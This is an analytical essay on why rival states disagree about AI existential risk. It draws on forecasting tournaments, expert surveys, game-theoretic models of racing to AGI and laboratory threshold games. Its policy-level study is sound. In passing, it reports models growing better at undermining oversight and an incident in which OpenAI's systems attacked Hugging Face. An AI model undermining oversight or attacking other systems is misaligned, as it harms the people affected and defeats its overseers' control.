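In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, debated for four months with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look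 for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. People who were very worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were, so some of the misplaced confidence was about other people's beliefs.

The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exchange, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. They discussed AI risk online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

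| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate of the risk than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

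The results show how hard it is to change people's minds, which is different from how narrow their ranges are. Many participants said that nobody can forecast so far ahead with much confidence. Still, an estimate of 0.12 percent leaves very little chance that the other side is right. In the crossing formula, it corresponds to a danger threshold about three spreads away, whereas 20 percent corresponds to less than one. A state that put the risk at 0.12 percent would hold back only if the loss were more than 830 times the gain.

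The two groups were also closer on some questions than these medians suggest. The median sceptic saw a 30 percent chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant saw a 40 percent chance. They differed mainly over timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. One sceptic thought the same policies were right whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent. Governments that reasoned this way could still agree to stop, even if they confidently disagreed about the risk.

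Scientists in other fields are not much easier to persuade. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had run joint studies with people they disagreed with. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated. These researchers could collect new data together, which is hard for two governments arguing about a threshold that nobody has crossed.

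Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control still varies greatly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also found no consensus on this, although experts then broadly agreed that existing systems were not capable enough to cause loss of control. According to the 2026 report, models have become better since January 2025 at planning and at undermining oversight, which also makes their capabilities harder to evaluate.

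Estimates of the risk also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, the median answer for the chance of human extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment was between 40 and 60 percent. AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median answer of 5 percent and an average of 16.2 percent, so a minority must have answered much higher than the rest. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend and was surveyed more than two years later. Even so, a minister could hear that the risk is 5 percent at one meeting and 50 percent at the next.

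Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, found more doubt within each expert's own answers. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to divide their probability among levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic, over three rounds in which the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. For AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes misuse by people, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5 percent on average if nobody took extra precautions. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts also gave substantial probability to less severe harm, which Saeri and colleagues take as a sign that the experts were more unsure about how bad the harm would be than about whether it would occur.

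A careless reader could still mistake the result for a confident one, because the 95 percent interval around that average runs only from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. The interval describes how precisely the survey measured the panel's average opinion, and a large enough panel would produce one just as narrow even if its members were deeply divided. A government that read the interval as the range in which the true risk lies would be far more confident than the experts it had consulted.

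Close agreement isn't proof of accuracy either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers a survey question about existential risk. The middle 90 percent of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among human experts. But models learn from overlapping text, so 241 similar answers are much weaker evidence than 241 independent ones. Agreement among a ministry's analysts is also weaker evidence if they all read the same reports.

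*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is often the wrong way to express this kind of doubt, because most of it comes from ignorance rather than chance. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star and two sides are blank, but you know nothing about the other three. The share of sides with a star is then at least one in six and at most four in six. CSET suggests reporting both numbers, and calls the lower one belief and the higher one plausibility. B could then say that it has little firm evidence of danger at 80 and also that A's fear is plausible. A single figure of 0.003 percent would leave out the plausibility of A's fear.

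### If the confident state knows more

B may be confident because it has better evidence, in which case asking it to doubt itself would be a mistake. Suppose B has good grounds for its estimate of 100 and its spread of 5, while A has only a rough guess of 75 with a spread of 20. If A trusts B's evidence and weights the two estimates by their precision, it arrives at about 98.5 and sees a risk of less than 0.01 percent. Both states then rightly go ahead. The same calculation favours caution if A has the good evidence. If A's spread is 5 and B's is 20, B arrives at about 76.5, sees a 77 percent risk and holds back.

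Confidence is therefore harmless when it is earned and the other side can check it. It is hard to see how a state could earn it about the danger threshold. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Election forecasters can learn from their mistakes that their ranges are too narrow, but no government has had such practice with the danger threshold. The calculations that reassured the Manhattan Project's scientists rested on well-tested physics, and no comparable science yet exists for loss of control.

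B might still have good evidence but refuse to share it, because its safety tests would reveal how its systems work. A then sees only B's confidence and can't tell whether it is justified.

If the two sides have to act before they can settle this, it matters who has to prove their case. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public risk, draws a comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the launch without large statistical trials to support them. It argues that contested and imprecise probabilities are normal in risk management, and that decision-makers have to work with them because doing nothing is also a choice. B therefore can't dismiss A's estimate merely because A can't prove it, though the worried side may still be wrong.

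### If the confidence is a pose

A government may also sound more certain than it is. If B tells A that it sees no danger and will go ahead regardless, A may offer more to get B to stop. The scorn in China's state newspapers and Trump's talk of hoaxes are therefore weak evidence of how sure either government was.

In such cases, more research on the threshold won't change B's position, because B already privately accepts that it might be wrong. B may want better terms, such as access to chips or a promise that a halt won't leave it permanently behind.

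However, pretended confidence can do as much damage as real confidence. In a trust dilemma, A may go ahead only because it believes B's confidence is real, and B may then follow, even though both privately judged the risk to be above their cut-offs.

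## The objection that a shared danger restrains neither side

The three cases all assume that two rivals who saw the danger clearly would hold back. If they would race anyway, their disagreements about the danger threshold, each other's progress or how sure anyone can be matter little. Tan argues for this bleaker view with a model in which two states each decide when to launch an AGI and only the first launch counts.

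### How the cost of catastrophe drops out

The state that launches first pays for its project and takes the prize if its system is safe. If the system is not safe, both states suffer the catastrophe. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the two payoffs are

launching first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival launch first: −(1 − π)D

where π is the chance that the system is safe, V is the prize, D is what a catastrophe costs each state and I is the cost of the project.

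Suppose the prize is worth 100, the project costs 10, and there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that does 1,000 in harm to each state. Launching first is worth 85 − 150 − 10, or −75, and letting the rival launch first is worth −150, so launching is better by 75. If the catastrophe does 10,000 in harm instead, the two figures are −1,425 and −1,500, and launching is still better by 75. The expected harm from catastrophe is the same whichever state launches first, so it cancels out of the comparison.

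A state may therefore launch even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from about 12 to 188. A worse catastrophe widens the region, and with a catastrophic loss of 10,000 it extends to nearly 1,800.

Under this objection, the disagreements discussed so far matter little. Each state compares two outcomes for itself, so the harm from a catastrophe cancels out even if the rivals estimate it very differently. A state's estimate of the danger matters only because it wins no prize if its launch fails. In the example, a state would launch unless it put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent.

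The harm from a catastrophe cancels out only if a state suffers equally whoever causes it. If losing control did 1,000 in harm to the builder but only 400 to its rival, the state would prefer to wait, because waiting would yield −60 and launching −75. An accident that stayed mostly in the builder's country would therefore deter the builder more than one that ruined the world. Tan suggests a similar deterrent, a deposit that a developer forfeits if it launches without a safety certificate, but concedes that nobody could afford the full amount, which is twice the harm from the catastrophe. Tan also suggests promising the loser part of the prize. In the example, a 44 percent share would remove the advantage of launching first.

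The objection also assumes that waiting does not make the first launch safer. In the model, the chance of safety rises with the time spent on research, but Tan compares the two roles at a single moment. Suppose one state's waiting delayed the first launch long enough to cut the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 10 percent. If a catastrophe is valued at −1,000, the state would still launch, because waiting is worth −100, less than launching is worth. If a catastrophe is valued at −10,000, the state would wait, because waiting is worth −1,000 and launching is worth −1,425.

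### The contrast with a nuclear standoff

In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, because its ability to retaliate deters the rival. Waiting is therefore worth about zero, and the losses from war don't cancel out when the state compares striking with waiting. With the same numbers, and an 85 percent chance that a first strike would disarm the rival, the prize would have to exceed 188 to justify striking. If the rival hid its weapons so well that this chance fell to 5 percent, the prize would have to exceed 19,200.

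Tan argues that no such retaliation is possible against AGI, because a rival that controlled its AGI would leave the other state powerless, and an AGI that nobody controlled would already have ruined both states.

But a rival could hold back even without fear of retaliation. In the suicide region, each state does worse by launching first than if neither launches, so the rival launches only because it expects the other state to launch. If each expected the other to wait, neither would have a reason to go first. Tan sets this possibility aside by starting the model when the race is already under way and treating the rival's advance as given.

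### When each state thinks its own system is safer

If the rivals disagree about whose system is safer, the expected loss from catastrophe no longer cancels out. Suppose a state sees a 15 percent risk in its own system and a 20 percent risk in its rival's. Letting the rival launch is now worth −200, so launching first is better by 125 instead of 75. If the catastrophe is worth −10,000 instead of −1,000, launching first is better by 575. Such a state therefore has more reason to launch first when it thinks a catastrophe would be worse.

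Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and attributes it to the heads of American AI companies, who have justified building powerful systems by pointing to less careful competitors. Both rivals can feel it at once, although at most one of them can be right. The state described earlier, which put its own danger threshold at 140 and its rival's at 100, would feel it strongly. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000, the premium alone would be worth about 157 to that state, more than the whole prize.

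The premium can also work in reverse, when a state thinks its own system is more dangerous than its rival's. One that sees a 20 percent risk in its own system and 15 percent in its rival's would still launch first if a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000, but would prefer to let the rival launch first if the loss were 10,000. So the rivals' beliefs about each other's safety matter even in a race that nobody can stop.

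Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race, because it would only raise estimates of the harm a catastrophe would do. If each side thought itself safer than its rival, the warning shot would speed up the race. The events of 2026 fit this prediction only partly. After OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, the Chinese commentator Zhong Yan blamed American carelessness, expressing the belief that creates a saviour premium. Yet OpenAI paused tests of powerful models that September while its competitors were free to continue. A company can lose customers and lawsuits after an accident, so it has private reasons for caution that a government may lack.

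### How sure a state must be that its rival will go ahead

The size of the loss from a catastrophe stops affecting a state's decision only when the state is certain that its rival will launch regardless, and few governments can be that certain. Suppose each state gets zero if both wait. In the example where a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, a state should launch only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to go ahead. If the loss is 10,000, that threshold rises to 95 percent.

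Tan accepts part of this objection. If a state could verify that its rival was years from launching, the rival's position would matter again, because the state would go back to weighing the catastrophe against the prize. But a trailing state that learned its rival was about to launch might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

Katzke and Futerman treat the rival's choice as open. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. The text implies that if only one races, the racing state gets 2 and the other gets 0, though their table reverses these two figures. With these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it believes there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. Inspections can therefore be far from perfect and still support an agreement. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, the threshold would rise to 50 percent.

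They value mutual restraint so highly because they think a race could start a war between great powers, end in loss of control, or, even if superintelligence is controlled, give a few people enough power to end democracy in the country that built it. Loss of control is more likely, they argue, if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That advantage would probably require a sudden leap in capabilities, since otherwise rivals would catch up, and a sudden leap would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. A government that thinks the danger threshold is far away will give little weight to the risk of losing control, so it would need to trust its rival more before holding back.

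In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste raises several risks, such as nuclear war and deliberate misuse, that would remain even if AI were well controlled. Haste also hurts safety research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of systems before the next one arrives.

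Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because reaching AGI first may not bring dominance. The leader might need a very large lead, and its rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. A state whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or not, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But racing is never worse in this table, and it is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would do better to race. Their case for restraint therefore relies on their further claim that cooperation brings its own benefits.

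They think no rival is certain to race, so they don't say what a state should do if one were. They warn that a state that races may provoke the race it feared. In 2025, they thought no race to AGI had begun, because governments had invested little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. That view is harder to defend now that President Trump has rejected a slowdown.

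### A model that contains both arguments

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show how the same rivals could either be trapped in a race or be able to avoid one. In their model, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and one of them is certain to reach AGI first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, which represents the average harm from the extra risk.

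Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 100 to a country and coming second is worth 20. If one country accelerates while the other doesn't, its chance of being first rises from 50 to 70 percent, an average gain of 16. Accelerating also creates a danger that both countries share. If the expected loss to each from that danger is below 16, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is above 16, neither gains by accelerating first, so mutual restraint is stable. A 2 percent chance of losing 1,000 would be enough, since the expected loss is 20.

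If one country is already accelerating, though, both will face the shared danger anyway, so the other gains by accelerating too, however great the danger is. This is Tan's result, and here it exists alongside the stable restraint that Katzke and Futerman describe. Which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Suppose the shared loss is 10, which is 6 too low to make restraint stable in a single round. If each round has an even chance of producing AGI, restraint is stable only if normal development is worth at least 6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 10 percent, an advantage of about 0.7 is enough. Restraint is therefore easier to establish while AGI still seems far away. Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial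 General Intelligence* that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Both countries in the RAND model see the same costs and benefits, and Abraham and colleagues leave differing perceptions to later research. Their condition suggests that in the single-round version, if one country puts the shared cost at 30 and the other at 10, the second would accelerate whatever the first does. The first would then accelerate too, even though it would have accepted mutual restraint.

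### Why stopping alone differs from stopping together

No catastrophe in the RAND model is bad enough to make a country hold back alone. In the model of Roussel and colleagues one can be, because a state that pauses may still win, and its win would be safe. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is the chance that its own system would be safe and r is the chance that its rival's would be. Both are 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. C is the cost of catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, and when it is 1 the loser gets nothing.

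This formula gives the earlier thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9 for equal rivals, a winner-takes-all prize and a technological uncertainty of 0.1. A mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each state. Racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 when C is above 1.59. A state that pauses while its rival races wins only 18 percent of the time and cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent, so it pauses alone only if C is above 8.86.

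The formulas give the following figures for other levels of uncertainty.

| Technological uncertainty | Chance of winning by racing alone | Cost above which a state joins a mutual pause | Cost above which it pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Nearly 100% | 2.33 | No realistic cost |
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.17 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.76 | 2.16 |

When the race is almost perfectly predictable, a state that pauses alone is sure to lose, and it won't do so however bad it thinks the catastrophe would be. This matches Tan's conclusion. Tan's argument explains why a state might refuse to pause alone, but it doesn't show that two states can't pause together. Two such states could still keep a mutual pause if each considered the catastrophe more than 2.33 times as bad as winning the prize is good.

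The first column reflects only doubt about who will win, because in Roussel and colleagues' formula somebody always wins, and racing carries the same 15 percent risk in every row. It is easy to misread because they describe technological uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

They sort the possible results into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause whatever the other does. In Trust, each pauses if the other will. In Preemption, a race is the only stable outcome. When the rivals are equal and the uncertainty is 0.1, a cost of 10 leads to Safe Harmony, a cost of 3 to Trust and a cost of 1 to Preemption.

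The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. If both put the cost at 3, the leader pauses, because it would still win 62 percent of the time against a racing laggard. The laggard races, because that raises its own chance from 12 to 38 percent. This case is the model's best support for the view that agreement isn't enough, since one state races even though both agree completely about the danger.

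The figures for mutual restraint also depend on the model's assumption that a pause ends with one of the states winning safely, so each still has a chance at the prize. If a permanent halt were worth no more to a state than losing safely, the state would join only if C were above 5.67, whatever the level of uncertainty.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This is weak evidence that either government would pause, because none of it shows how many times worse a government thinks a catastrophe would be than losing the prize.

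### Two rivals with different fears

Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs to future work, but their formulas allow a simple test. Suppose two equal rivals know each other's views, and one rates the harm from a catastrophe at 3 while the other rates it at 1.

At an uncertainty of 0.1, the calmer state gets 0.57 by racing against a rival that pauses and 0.50 by pausing too, so it races. It also races if its rival does. The more fearful state would pause if its rival did, but against a racing rival it gets −0.19 by pausing and −0.03 by racing. Both therefore race, although both would be better off if they both paused.

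At an uncertainty of 0.2, the more fearful state gets 0.02 by pausing against a racing rival and −0.03 by racing, so it pauses whatever its rival does. The calmer state knows this and pauses too, because against a pausing rival it gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.48 by racing. The margins are so small that a slight change in the assumptions could reverse the result.

In the more predictable race, the disagreement causes the harm. If both states put the cost at 2, the average of their estimates, a mutual pause would be stable. In theory, a fairly small concession to the calmer state, worth a little over 7 percent of the prize and conditional on its pausing, would prevent the harm by removing that state's reason to race.

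We can test a disagreement about the danger threshold in a similar way. Suppose both states put the cost at 3 and gain the same speed by racing as before, but each estimates the risk itself. At an uncertainty of 0.1, a state joins a mutual pause if it puts the risk above 9.7 percent, and it pauses alone only above 30 percent. With a system at 80 and a spread of 20, a state that puts the danger threshold at 100 sees a risk of 16 percent, so it would join a mutual pause but wouldn't pause alone. A state that puts the threshold at 120 sees a risk of 2.3 percent and races, so the first state races too. At an uncertainty of 0.2, the risk required falls to 6.6 percent for joining a mutual pause and 12 percent for pausing alone. The first state then pauses even on its own, while the second still races.

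## Whether shared uncertainty can support mutual caution

Two rivals share uncertainty about the danger threshold when both hold wide, overlapping ranges for it and each knows that the other does. This offers some hope of caution, since more doubt usually favours restraint in a single decision. But in laboratory games, groups usually avoid disaster when they know where it begins and almost never do when they are unsure.

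### When nobody knows who will gain

Uncertainty may make it easier to agree on rules. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in 1985 that people who choose a constitution don't know what position they will hold under it, so they tend to favour rules they could accept from any position. Oran Young, who studies environmental treaties, applied this idea, known as the "veil of uncertainty", to agreements between states in 1994.

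Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, models the argument with two countries that share a pollution problem. Every unit of pollution that either country cuts benefits both, but neither yet knows how much. For each country, the benefit per unit could be anything from 0 to 1. Kolstad measures how hard it is to agree by the payment one country would have to make to get the other to accept the plan that is best for the two together.

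If cutting pollution costs both countries the same, the plan looks equally good to both before they know how much each will benefit, so neither has to pay the other to agree. The plan requires equal cuts from both, so once they learn their benefits, a country is worse off under it if the other's benefit is more than about 1.4 times its own. Kolstad's formulas imply that this would happen to one of the two about 71 percent of the time.

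Na and Shin found something similar with three countries. All three stay in a treaty that they negotiate before learning who gains most, but one or more may leave if they learn this before negotiating. Finus and Pintassilgo report in *International environmental agreements under uncertainty* (2012) that later papers confirmed this, and they call the result intriguing given how hard researchers are working to reduce the uncertainty.

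Two AI powers might benefit in the same way from a rule that neither will train systems beyond some level without outside checks. A state that doesn't know which of them will be ahead in ten years can't tell whether the rule will hold it back or protect it. In 2026, however, the United States is ahead, and critics on both sides have judged a slowdown by its effect on that lead.

Kolstad's model includes such a known difference. A country that can cut pollution at less than half the other's cost needs a payment to accept the joint plan, even when neither country knows its own benefits, because the plan gives it most of the work. A rule covering only capabilities that neither state expects to reach for years would therefore be easier to agree on than a pause at present positions.

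Some scholars of international agreements think uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Kolstad cites Cooper, who examined a century of public health agreements and concluded that countries are unlikely to cooperate systematically when cooperation is costly and its benefits are uncertain. He also cites Iida, who argues that states cooperate less readily when nobody knows how the underlying system works. Uncertainty about the danger threshold is of this kind. Kolstad's model also ends when the countries agree, and uncertainty that helps two states accept a limit may not make them keep to it.

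### Why an unknown threshold tempts states to cheat

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) examines when countries would keep such a promise. In its model, each country chooses how much to cut its emissions, and all suffer a catastrophe if their combined cuts fall short of a threshold.

Suppose everyone knows the threshold, the catastrophe would do great harm, and every country but one is doing its share. The remaining country would bring the catastrophe on itself and the others if it did slightly less than its share, so it does its share too. This has the same structure as a trust dilemma, and a treaty can work simply by specifying what each country should do.

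If nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, a country that cuts slightly less makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely. It saves the full cost of the cuts it skips but bears only part of the added danger. Each country then has a reason to cheat even if all the others do their share, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

Uncertainty about the damage does not have this effect. If countries judge outcomes by their average value, a catastrophe that could do anywhere from 300 to 900 in damage influences them as much as one that would certainly do 600. They would still suffer the whole loss at once if they fell short of a known threshold.

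In Barrett's main example, 20 countries must together make 600 units of cuts to avoid a catastrophe. Avoiding it is worthwhile for the group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50. Each country will do its share, if the others do, when the loss would be at least 420.5 each. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 450 to 750, eliminating the danger is worthwhile for the group when the loss would be at least 153 each. But Barrett calculates that countries would coordinate to eliminate it only if the loss were at least 13,323 each.

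Barrett's figure of 8,703 for a much narrower range, 590 to 610, looks too pessimistic. It would mean that even slight doubt ruins coordination, but by the payoff formula in the same paper, a country whose 19 partners all did their share would gain by doing less only if its loss from the catastrophe were under about 590. The same check gives 10,950 for the range from 450 to 750. In this model, doubt therefore still does great damage to coordination when the range is wide, but much less when it is narrow.

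### What happened in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played a game in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of its four versions. The researchers did not tell them that the game was about the climate.

Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group contributed too few chips, every player lost €15. Players also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody could end up owing money. Before choosing how many chips to contribute, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but they were not binding.

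When the group needed exactly 150 chips, each player would finish with €32.50 if all ten gave 15. A player who gave nothing while the other nine gave 15 would finish with €22.75, because the group would fall short. If nobody gave anything, each would finish with €16.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. The group would do best to contribute all 200 and remove the danger. But a player who kept back one of the expensive chips would save €1, lose €0.05 in benefit and raise everyone's chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which costs each player €0.15 on average. That player would be €0.80 better off, while the ten players together would lose €2 in benefit and added risk, twice what the chip cost.

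Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation fail. They kept the average threshold at 150 and varied the range around it, with 500 students in total. In their theory, cooperation fails once the range is wider than 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 a player saves by keeping an expensive chip. The table combines the two experiments.

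| Threshold, in chips | Loss per player | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

Doubt about the damage did not harm cooperation, but doubt about the threshold ended it almost as soon as the range of possible thresholds passed the dividing line. When the range was 145 to 155, six groups were not certain to avoid the loss, but each still had at least a 30 percent chance of doing so. When it was 140 to 160, no group avoided the loss.

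In the 2012 experiment, players who didn't know the threshold proposed an average target of 166 chips, but their groups contributed an average of only 77. Many of these players used their proposals and pledges to get others to contribute. Players who knew the threshold proposed an average of 152 chips, and their groups contributed 151. They trusted each other more because each could see that the others had strong reasons to keep their word. Still, two groups failed in the simplest version, each because one player gave much less than promised.

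These results provide less independent evidence than you would expect from the number of students. The 2014 figures for a threshold of exactly 150 and for a range of 100 to 200 match those of 2012, so the two papers may share those participants. Groups can also fail when they know the threshold. In an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues, which Barrett discusses, groups of six knew the target but couldn't communicate, and only five of ten groups reached it.

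### When even the odds are unknown

The students didn't know the threshold, but they knew that every value in the range was equally likely. With AI, governments don't know even the odds of where the threshold lies, a kind of uncertainty economists call ambiguity.

*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* tested how uncertainty about a threshold affects cooperation. Every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Groups generally did worse when the threshold was uncertain, and especially badly under ambiguity, when they didn't know the odds either. Groups did better if members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly. However, *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies find worse results under ambiguity than under known odds, while others find no significant effect.

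According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups cooperate more when they know that a threshold exists somewhere than when the harm has no threshold at all. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment also gave chips, although the theory predicted they would give none. When the threshold lay between 100 and 200, 36 percent gave exactly ten chips, which were all of their cheap ones and none of their expensive ones. Governments that behaved this way would take cheap safety measures and keep building more capable systems.

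### Nine small steps

We can put the same problem on the capability scale. Suppose that a state's system is at 50 and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. The state can advance in steps of 5. It gains G from each safe step, but if it crosses the threshold, both it and its rival lose 10G. The state finds out immediately if it has crossed.

If the loss is ten times the gain, a step is worth taking only if its chance of crossing the threshold is below 9.1 percent. The first step has a 5 percent chance. Each safe step rules out the lowest part of the remaining range, so the next step is more likely to cross. The chance is 6.3 percent for a step from 70 and 8.3 percent for a step from 90. From 95 it reaches the 9.1 percent cut-off, so another step is worth nothing on average and the state stops.

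The state has planned nine steps, and the risk of each is below its cut-off when it takes that step. But at the outset, the chance that it will cross the danger threshold at some step is 45 percent.

The state expects to gain 6.75G from the steps, since only the safe ones bring a gain. It also has a 45 percent chance of losing 10G, which is an expected loss of 4.5G, so its expected net gain is 2.25G. If its rival stays at 50 and gains nothing, the rival also expects to lose 4.5G, and the two together expect to lose 2.25G. If the state cared about its rival's loss as much as its own, its cut-off would be 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent, and it wouldn't take even the first step.

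A state that knew the threshold was at 100 would also stop at 95, but it would gain 9G without danger. The table shows the cases between these two, with the range always centred on 100.

| Possible thresholds | Where the state stops | Chance of crossing on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 95 | 0% |
| 90 to 110 | 90 | 0% |
| 75 to 125 | 75 | 0% |
| 70 to 130 | 75 | 8% |
| 60 to 140 | 85 | 31% |
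| 50 to 150 | 95 | 45% |

A little doubt makes the state more careful. It stops at the lowest level where the threshold could be, because one more step would be too dangerous. Once the range of possible thresholds is more than 55 points wide, each step is so much less likely to cross the threshold that the state enters the range. This width is the counterpart of Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line. For a state that counted both states' losses, the line would be at 105 points. Between 55 and 105 points, the pair would do better if the state stopped at the bottom of the range, but the state does better for itself by going on.

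The single-decision result still holds here. If the state had to choose between staying at 50 and jumping to 95 for a gain of G, it would stay, because the jump would carry a 45 percent chance of disaster. A big enough reward would persuade it to jump, but it would still be more careful than when it takes small steps. Suppose it earned G for every 5 points but could move only once, and got nothing if it crossed the threshold. It would then do best to jump to 75, with a 25 percent chance of crossing. It goes further in small steps because it keeps what it has already earned if a later step crosses the threshold.

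So far, the example has had only one state advancing. If both advance together and each gains G from its own steps whatever the other does, each has an expected gain of 2.25G from going to 95. Both consider the gamble worthwhile, so shared uncertainty doesn't restrain them, but neither is forced into a race it would rather avoid.

The two states are trapped if a step is valuable only because it puts a state ahead. Suppose that both choose each step at the same moment, that a one-step lead is worth G, and that the state behind loses the same amount. Up to 95, each state does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. If the rival stays put, advancing gains a lead at an acceptable risk. If the rival advances, staying put leaves the state behind without protecting it, because both systems face the same threshold. Both states therefore reach 95 with neither ahead, and each has an expected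 loss of 4.5G.

The advantage of small steps over a single secret leap is that they can give rival states time to respond to each other. If each state could see the other's step and match it before it gave any advantage, the first step would bring a 5 percent chance of disaster and no lead, so neither state would have a reason to take it.

### Standing on a slope

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) similarly describes the brink of war as "a curved slope that one can stand on with some risk of slipping", rather than the edge of a cliff, where someone can stand firmly, look down and decide whether to jump. The slope gets steeper towards the chasm, but unevenly, and neither the person on it nor anyone watching knows quite how much more dangerous the next few steps would be.

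Two rival states that know where the danger threshold lies have good reason to stop short of it. When its location is uncertain, they have no particular point at which to stop. They can agree that crossing it would be terrible and still disagree about every step in AI development, because each step adds only a little danger.

Surviving a few steps can also mislead the rival states. Schelling points out that someone who survives one round of Russian roulette shouldn't conclude that the game is safe. In the stepwise example, each step is more dangerous than the last, even if all the earlier ones were safe.

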